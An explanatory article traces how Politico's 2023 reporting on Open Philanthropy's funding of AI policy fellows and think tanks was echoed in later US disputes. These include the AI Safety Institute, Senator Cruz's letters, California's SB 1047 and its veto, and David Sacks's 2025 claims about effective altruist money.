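# How Politico's reporting on effective altruist funding was used in later US fights over AI policy

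## What Politico reported and what its subjects answered

In October 2023 the US news organization Politico began a series of articles on who was paying for artificial intelligence (AI) policy work in Washington. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon traced much of the money to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the effective altruism movement. Over the next three years, opponents of AI safety rules used the articles, or made the same case from other sources, in fights over a federal testing body, a California bill and eventually whether to slow AI development at all.

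Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began at Oxford University, and its early adherents prioritized cheap ways of saving lives, such as mosquito nets. Part of the movement later made catastrophic risk from AI a top priority, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it launched a fellowship program that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and then funds them there for a year or two. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle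 of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

### The articles

Politico's first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), came out on 13 October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. It also totaled Open Philanthropy's gifts to think tanks: over $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, and $55 million and then $42 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

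At least four more articles followed in December. One covered RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. Schreckinger's Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) recounted that Bordelon had obtained audio of a meeting where RAND employees worried about the think tank's AI work. Another article, Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), described a "culture clash" between EA newcomers and Washington's policy professionals.

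By February 2024, Politico's coverage had moved on to direct lobbying. Bordelon (2024), in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists and each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Their backers included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports. These were small sums for Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022.

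Together, the articles contain what can be called the funding argument, which is that lawmakers should distrust AI safety policy because a small group of wealthy donors pays for the people who promote it. Bordelon never laid the argument out in steps, but it has four: donors pay for people, those people reach offices that write rules, they move attention to existential risk, and leading AI companies benefit. The kind and quality of the evidence differ from step to step, and a reader can accept that donors pay for people without accepting that companies benefit.

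### Donors pay for people

The evidence here is documentary and comes mostly from the donor, Open Philanthropy, which published the 2022 fellowship's funding of $2,869,940 and the names and hosts of all fifteen fellows. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms that it gave CSET $55 million over five years to get started. The $42 million figure for 2021 matches one that CSET posted. Open Philanthropy put its August 2021 grant at $38.92 million, and a smaller grant that January probably accounts for the difference.

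Bordelon's RAND total was, if anything, too low. He counted $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, bringing the 2023 total to at least $26 million, and Open Philanthropy later listed its biosecurity gift to RAND at $14 million. He was less exact about the purpose of the April gift, which he described as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", the name of one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over the money and put it into a policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology and security, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

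Nobody at Open Philanthropy or Horizon denied the payments, but they disputed that Open Philanthropy controlled the fellowship. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the grantmaker until they could set up their own legal entity, and that even then Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. The original call for applicants seems at odds with this account, since it went out in Open Philanthropy's name and promised that "we" would introduce candidates to hiring managers. But Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he ran the project independently while Open Philanthropy incubated it, so "we" may well have referred to his project. He added that Horizon turns away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

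David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from, and called for full disclosure. The public call for applicants counts against his opinion about motive, but his demand for disclosure is harder to answer. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from it. Later tax filings do not fully show where Horizon's money came from. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable among the largest gifts for 2024, and both organizations pass on money for donors whom the filings do not name.

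EA funders did not invent outside funding for government staff either. Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also fund congressional technology fellows. Politico had already covered the practice in December 2022, when Alex Thompson reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook". On 3 December 2023 Bordelon reported on an AAAS program that placed AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, but people who later used the funding argument said less about that program.

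### Those people reach offices that write rules

Much of the evidence that Horizon fellows worked in important offices came from Horizon's own website. Bordelon reported in October that a fellow worked for each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. The practice was legal, and Bordelon cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

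The October article offers less evidence that fellows influenced the text of bills than that they worked in congressional offices. Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills. He cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum and an Open Philanthropy page that listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's duties. That phrase comes from a general description of congressional work in the 2021 call for applicants, written before anyone had a placement. Young's office replied that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce aide said the fellow there had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides supervised his fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow in his office was helping with the licensing plan. Of the fifteen fellows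 in the first cohort, only two went to Congress, while three went to agencies and ten to think tanks and nonprofits.

The evidence about RAND is stronger because it includes documents. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final.

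Senator Ted Cruz summarized the main finding of Politico's RAND article in a 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, above all for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

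RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines keep funders away from its analysis. Bordelon noted that Alstott's email and the $5.5 million gift came in the same month, but the timing is only suggestive. Alstott and Matheny had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before they joined RAND, so the administration would probably have listened to them without a grant. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), a later story about CSET, makes the general point that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

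### They move attention to existential risk

Bordelon relied almost entirely on critics for the claim that the network was crowding out other concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress has a short attention span for technology and may legislate on AI only once, so the issues it addresses then would displace all others.

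If Venkatasubramanian was right about Congress, the worry is serious. But neither he nor Bordelon offered a measure of displacement, such as a count of hearings or bills before and after the fellows arrived. Hiday, responding for RAND, said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That does not fully answer Venkatasubramanian, who was talking about the attention of legislators rather than analysts.

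In August 2022 Open Philanthropy was still telling applicants, in a Google document, that the program would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot and Levine said that nobody screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. That is compatible with the document if one reads it as describing who was likely to apply, since a program that advertises an interest will attract people who share it even without screening.

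The December articles added testimony that Open Philanthropy's money influenced what researchers said. Bordelon told Schreckinger that the grants made researchers who doubted the focus on existential risk reluctant to go on record. Several critics in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* asked for anonymity for that reason. Readers cannot check what they said, but their reluctance is some evidence for Bordelon's claim. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said on the record that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to frame issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first of those grants. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, conceded "genuine and important expert disagreement" about existential risk from AI and asked critics to weigh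 the arguments instead of dismissing them.

Much of that article covers the newcomers' lifestyle, including a group house in Northwest Washington, polyamory, and a fondness for going by three initials. None of this bears on whether the risk is real, but it gave later opponents terms such as "cult". The article also includes evidence that the newcomers were persuading fewer people than its opening suggests. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Valerie Foushee pushed back in public. Representative Ted Lieu stayed noncommittal when an advocate pressed him to restrict open-source models, and the economist Robin Hanson had heard that EAs "were having trouble getting through".

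### Leading AI companies benefit

Bordelon documented the ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies well. Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million the following year. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

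Ties like these create an interest but do not show that the policies would serve it. For that argument, Bordelon turned again to Raji and Venkatasubramanian. Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to meet its demands. This is a charge of regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Stretton went further and described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", which is accurate only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry.

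Levine rejected the suggestion of a financial motive. He said that the OpenAI money was a grant that bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models, the most advanced systems, would burden the companies that build them and so give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would fall outside the rules.

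Bordelon wrote that many AI experts disputed this, and quoted Venkatasubramanian as saying that any limit on who may do "risky" AI work gives today's leaders an advantage. If a rule covers only the largest models, a small company that builds small ones escapes the cost, as Levine said. But a small company that hopes to catch up with OpenAI will eventually have to build a model the rule covers, and OpenAI can absorb the cost more easily, so Raji was right about that kind of company.

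The companies also disagreed about which policies would benefit them. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Hanson gave *DC vs. Silicon Valley* an explanation that doesn't depend on greed. He said many EAs believe that a few closely watched developers are safer than many, so they mind concentration less. When Schreckinger asked Bordelon whether this was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying, Bordelon said he did not think it was either/or, and that even critics considered most of these people true believers.

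### Telling descent from resemblance

The argument began to change as soon as others repeated it. Four days after the October article, Lazzaro, citing Politico, told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence across Washington. Bordelon had called Horizon "little-known" and had quoted Venkatasubramanian's remark that it was all "kind of hidden", but Lazzaro added the word "covertly".

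Most later uses are harder to trace. Some critics cite Politico, as Cruz did in his footnotes, and only a citation is firm evidence that they drew on its reporting. Others repeat facts that Politico reported first but give no source, which proves little when the facts were also public elsewhere. The Washington Examiner, for instance, put Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million, exactly the sum of Bordelon's two figures, but its reporter could have found both figures on the two organizations' websites. Still others make a similar argument from their own sources. Chris Padilla of IBM told reporters in November 2023 that open-source developers suspected "a cabal to kill open-source AI", and they may have reached that suspicion without reading Bordelon.

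## How the argument was used against the AI Safety Institute and SB 1047

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidance on AI risks and test advanced models. Its plan to give grants to outside researchers drew an early complaint from Congress.

### The House Science Committee's letter

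On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, led the group. The members asked NIST to award the money transparently and to brief them on how it would choose recipients. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes their view that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from outside criticism. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), they feared that NIST would pay for invalid evaluation methods or for research that companies kept secret.

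The members never mentioned effective altruism or a donor. Their footnotes cite a RAND report and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, so they probably had that part of the field in mind, but they criticized its methods, not its funding. The link to donors came from Politico, which, as VentureBeat later recounted, connected the letter to a possible AISI grant to RAND, and RAND to tech billionaires and EA. Nextgov covered the same letter without making these connections. Politico may have been right about which grant worried the committee, but a reader who knew the letter only from Politico could easily conclude that a bipartisan committee had objected to EA money.

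The members were not trying to close the institute either. One of them, Jay Obernolte, sponsored a House bill in 2024 to give it a basis in law. That January, weeks after the letter, four senators from both parties asked for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). By March, Senator Schumer had announced that NIST would get up to that amount.

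### Cruz's letter to RAND

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent his letter to RAND on 13 September 2024. Unlike the House members, he cited Bordelon by name, so readers can compare the two accounts claim by claim.

| Subject | Politico | Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| RAND and the executive order | RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts; RAND spoke of initial recommendations | Repeats this, and adds that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official made to Congress |
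| Open Philanthropy | A grantmaker with financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | "the charitable arm of these AI companies" |
| Gifts to RAND in 2023 | $15.5 million | $16 million |
| The danger | Lawmakers neglect bias and misinformation, and leading companies gain | Established companies gain, and the government censors speech |

Cruz's footnote for "the charitable arm" cites Bordelon's February 2024 article on lobbying. Politico had reported ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies, and Lazzaro also used "tied to" when summarizing the first article in Fortune. A company funds and controls its charitable arm, but Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it was Open Philanthropy that gave a grant to OpenAI. If Open Philanthropy belonged to the companies, Cruz would not need to show that the policies it supports would benefit them, which was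 the weakest step in Bordelon's reporting.

The $16 million is the correct total of two gifts Open Philanthropy made under its AI program, excluding a separate biosecurity gift. But Cruz described the money's purpose as loosely as Bordelon had. Open Philanthropy says Matheny spent part of the larger gift on a research center on China and RAND's graduate school.

Cruz's biggest addition was an accusation of censorship. He argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked, that it would use AI safety standards for the same purpose, and that RAND had helped with both. His evidence was two Department of Homeland Security contracts for misinformation research, a RAND report on policing false information in the metaverse, and a RAND paper that discussed content moderation rules for AI. None of this came from Politico, and the government, not a donor,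 paid for the contracts.

The charge also fits badly with the reporting he cited. The critics in Bordelon's reporting complained that Open Philanthropy's money drew attention away from misinformation and toward extinction, whereas Cruz thought the people it paid were far too interested in misinformation. RAND is large enough to have done both kinds of work, but Cruz gave no evidence that Open Philanthropy had funded or wanted the misinformation research.

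### The institute's staff, legal basis and name

Some of the opposition to AISI was about belief and had little to do with money. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They reportedly feared that his ties to EA and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST. A month later, Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the report "controversial".

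Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert VentureBeat quoted by name, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for tasks such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers. The U.S. Department of Commerce went ahead with the appointment in April. Its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes Christiano's job as testing frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. The sources' reported complaint would have applied to almost anyone close to EA, since it was not about his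 competence or pay.

In November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. The letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), lists the Centre's comments on US policy, its staff's lobbying in Washington and a San Francisco conference it hosted with the British government's AI Safety Institute. These are plausibly political activities, but the law also requires that a foreign principal direct, request or largely pay for them. Cruz showed that foreigners run the Centre and that it does joint research with the British institute, but not that the British government directed, requested or largely paid for its work in the United States.

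He did not mention EA, Open Philanthropy or any other private donor in that letter. He again warned of censorship, this time by Europeans. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Lance Gooden (2026) released a letter asking the Justice Department for a similar inquiry into foreign-linked groups.

The 2024 effort to give AISI a basis in law failed, and Obernolte said the following February that he would try again, according to *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025). Cruz was well placed to obstruct a Senate version because his committee oversees NIST. His letters show that he disliked the institute's work, and in one he called NIST's safety standards "woke". But he did not discuss the bill in either letter, so they do not show that the funding argument contributed to its failure.

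By then President Trump had revoked the executive order, and Fortune (2025) was reporting that layoffs might end AISI because most of its staff were still on probation. AISI survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. None of his reasons involved EA or its donors. His complaint resembles the charge that Cruz had added to Politico's reporting, but many Republicans were talking about censorship, so he may not have taken it from Cruz.

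The institute also had Republican support. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025) says that the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asked in May for the institute to be given a larger role. Government Executive (2026) reported in January that the administration was still counting on the renamed center for security analyses of leading models.

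### SB 1047 and the Center for AI Safety

The funding argument had a stronger basis in California. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 there in February 2024. The bill had three official sponsors, which are outside groups that help write and promote a bill, and one of them had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a size that no known model had reached. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to switch off the models they directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained.

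The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047, describes the bill's sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, probably supplied the technical expertise. Encode Justice is a youth organization. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and the bill included its proposal.

Opponents used the funding argument in several forms. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied to a list of EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Brian Chau made the argument more explicitly in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, where he wrote that the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors". In a From the New World post quoting his own article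 for Reason, he named Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Chau based his charge on a letter by Lofgren, who opposed the bill. He quoted four of her objections: that there was little evidence for the bill, that it would hurt open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models, that its thresholds were arbitrary, and that catastrophic risk was a federal matter. He then offered to "make it explicit about what she has implied" and brought up the billionaires who pay the Center for AI Safety's salaries. None of the four objections implies anything about donors. Politico had also brought up donors in its account of the letter that Lofgren led in 2023.

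The policy analyst Dean Ball made the most careful case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the media company Pirate Wires. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he called "EA's money arm", and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He added that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, one of Wiener's main causes, including $500,000 to a sponsor of one of his earlier bills. Ball also listed the Centre for the Governance of AI among the groups that EA largely staffed and funded, so the funding argument was available to Cruz when he wrote to Garland.

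None of these writers cited Politico as a source on the funding. Politico had reported in February that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, but the writers could also have found this in the grant records that Open Philanthropy publishes.

Ball has much better evidence of influence over a bill's text than Bordelon had for the Horizon fellows in Congress. Even the bill's supporters agree that the sponsors shaped it, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recalls that an ex-girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to Wiener at someone's request. But the center sponsored the bill openly, and it set up a separate lobbying arm partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help. The housing grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had allies in common, which is weak evidence about why he took up AI.

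### Objections that had nothing to do with donors

Most of the public case against the bill did not depend on who funded the Center for AI Safety. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Yann LeCun of Meta feared that the bill would hurt open models, because a developer who releases a model for anyone to modify cannot control what others do with it. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* sets out other industry complaints, including that developers would have to certify under penalty of perjury that a model was safe before they had tested it, and that start-ups would have to pay for compliance long before they knew whether their product worked. The start-up founder Daniel Jeffries told Goldman that he wanted rules for particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, rather than for models.

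Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 to answer objections like these. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that the amendments changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and let the state seek civil penalties only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. The changes won over at least one opponent, Samuel Hammond of a centrist think tank.

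Chau admitted that the bill had "genuinely improved", especially on criminal liability, but he treated the late amendments as a trick to win good publicity. He had a point about one of them, since supporters advertised the removal of a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, while the final bill still created a Board of Frontier Models. But his complaint about donors did not concern the bill's contents, so no amendment could have met it.

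### Did the bill serve large AI companies?

Some opponents of SB 1047 claimed that it would benefit large companies. One, quoted on a Chamber of Progress page, called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". The same page lists TechNet among the bill's opponents. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that TechNet's members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple.

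Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill in their own names, while Microsoft was officially neutral. Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks advised, supported it. Anthropic at first asked for extensive changes, got most of them and then supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten concluded that opposition from three of the biggest companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong".

Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, gives a reason why the big AI companies would object to SB 1047. The bill worked through liability, which no firm wants more of, whereas licensing might have protected them, as Raji had warned. A company might still accept a burden that hurts its rivals more, but the bill exempted any rival that spent less than $100 million on training a model, so most of the big companies' competitors would have escaped it. Their opposition is good evidence that they expected the bill to hurt them.

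Anthropic was the most obvious place to look for a link between the donor's holdings and the bill. It was the company closest to Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz still held a stake in it, which the Washington Examiner reports he moved to his charity only in 2025. But Anthropic used its influence to weaken the bill's enforcement, which disappointed the safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded, so the company and the donor's grantees disagreed over enforcement.

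Ball avoided this problem by counting "Big Tech" among the bill's opponents and arguing that the advocates themselves stood to gain, since people who draft a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. Hendrycks had also co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services under the bill. This is the opponents' best answer, because it identifies a specific interest and does not assume that Google misjudged its own interests. The conflict was real enough for Hendrycks to announce that he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave away at about $20 million. That leaves the prospect of influence and government jobs, which could motivate almost anyone who helps to write a regulation.

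Supporters of SB 1047 also pointed to their opponents' financial ties. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the most aggressive campaign against the bill in the name of "little tech", had invested in OpenAI, and that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The firm had also backed a billion-dollar start-up founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, but did not mention the investment. Members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, then relied on her as an academic authority. Lovely added that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capitalists.

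Fortune's readers should have known about Li's investor, just as Washington should have known who paid the Horizon fellows. But whether her claim about the shutdown rule was right did not depend on who had invested in her company. Wiener said he had never meant the rule to apply to open models, and he amended the bill to make that clear. This suggests that Li was wrong about his intention but had some reason to read the text as she did.

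### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the funding argument, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention donors, EA or the sponsors. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He also wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Jeffries and Lofgren had made similar points about regulating uses and the lack of evidence. Newsom's concern about small models was nearly the opposite of what most opponents had argued, because they feared the bill would reach small developers.

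Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so he would have had little reason to mention any distrust of the bill's backers in it. He may have left out other motives too. Astral Codex Ten suspected the influence of Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, but offered no proof that it was decisive. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, had asked Newsom in August to veto the bill. He opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

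Newsom named the US AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. Sixteen days earlier, Cruz had told RAND that NIST's safety standards, which the institute was helping to write, were a means of controlling speech.

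## How the argument reached the White House and the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

Bordelon wrote about particular grants and offices. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, began to use EA money to explain why so many Americans distrust AI.

### David Sacks and the state laws

By June 2025 Sacks was posting on X about EA billionaires. The Senate was then debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House had already passed. If a few donors were behind the demand for AI rules, senators could vote for the moratorium without worrying about defying their constituents. But on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

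Some of the loudest opposition came from Republicans who had their own reasons. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, who called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she had not known it was in the bill when she voted for it. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wanted light regulation but thought some guardrails were important. Neither woman's objection can easily be traced to Moskovitz.

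In October Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people, and held it mainly responsible for the rush of state legislation. He added that the company had consistently been "a foe of the Trump administration", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The regulatory capture charge was a more direct argument for overriding the states, since it treated their laws as one company's business strategy. Sacks could point to California, which had just enacted SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, with Anthropic's endorsement. But the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not affect most of the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

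Sacks made his broadest version of the argument in November. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with more than $1 billion from EA donors. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two percentages, but it also found that the American share had risen four points since 2022. If donors were turning Americans against AI in those years, the share should probably have fallen.

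The November post came as the administration was trying again to override state AI laws. Congress again declined, and in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. He justified the order by saying that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and he did not mention donors. The funding argument may have made the order easier to defend to Republicans, but it did not win Sacks the votes he needed in Congress.

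Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt for his account of the money, and Roytburg's article mentions no use of Politico's reporting. Sacks's argument resembles Bordelon's, though, and he may well have read Bordelon.

### How Weiss-Blatt reached her totals

Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, began with two summaries of public grant data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million. In a post saved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that neither summary included $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. She added that amount to each total and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she summed up as "over $1 billion".

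Only the $665 million in her figure has a visible connection to Politico. It came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave in 2021, and Bordelon wrote about the gift in March 2024. But the institute also discloses the gift, so Weiss-Blatt could have found it without him. The sum also differs in kind from the numbers she added it to, because a nonprofit has not necessarily spent a gift it has received.

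Weiss-Blatt also argued in Fortune that the field is "a top down" movement, not a grassroots one, and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" its largest donor. If one grantmaker matters that much, many of the groups on her map would probably shrink or close without it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied in the same article that the hundreds of groups share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. Both could be right, because a shared funder makes groups dependent but does not necessarily direct them. Showing that it does would take other evidence, such as instructions or joint plans.

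The totals do not support Sacks's claim about public opinion because they combine advocacy with technical research, and a grant to study the inside of a neural network probably changes few voters' minds. Sacks would need to know how much money went to persuading the public, and whether it persuaded them. Some money was certainly spent on this by 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video it paid another creator to make. This shows that money can buy an audience, but the newspaper described it as a change of strategy after a decade of funding nonprofits, so most of the earlier spending could not have worked this way.

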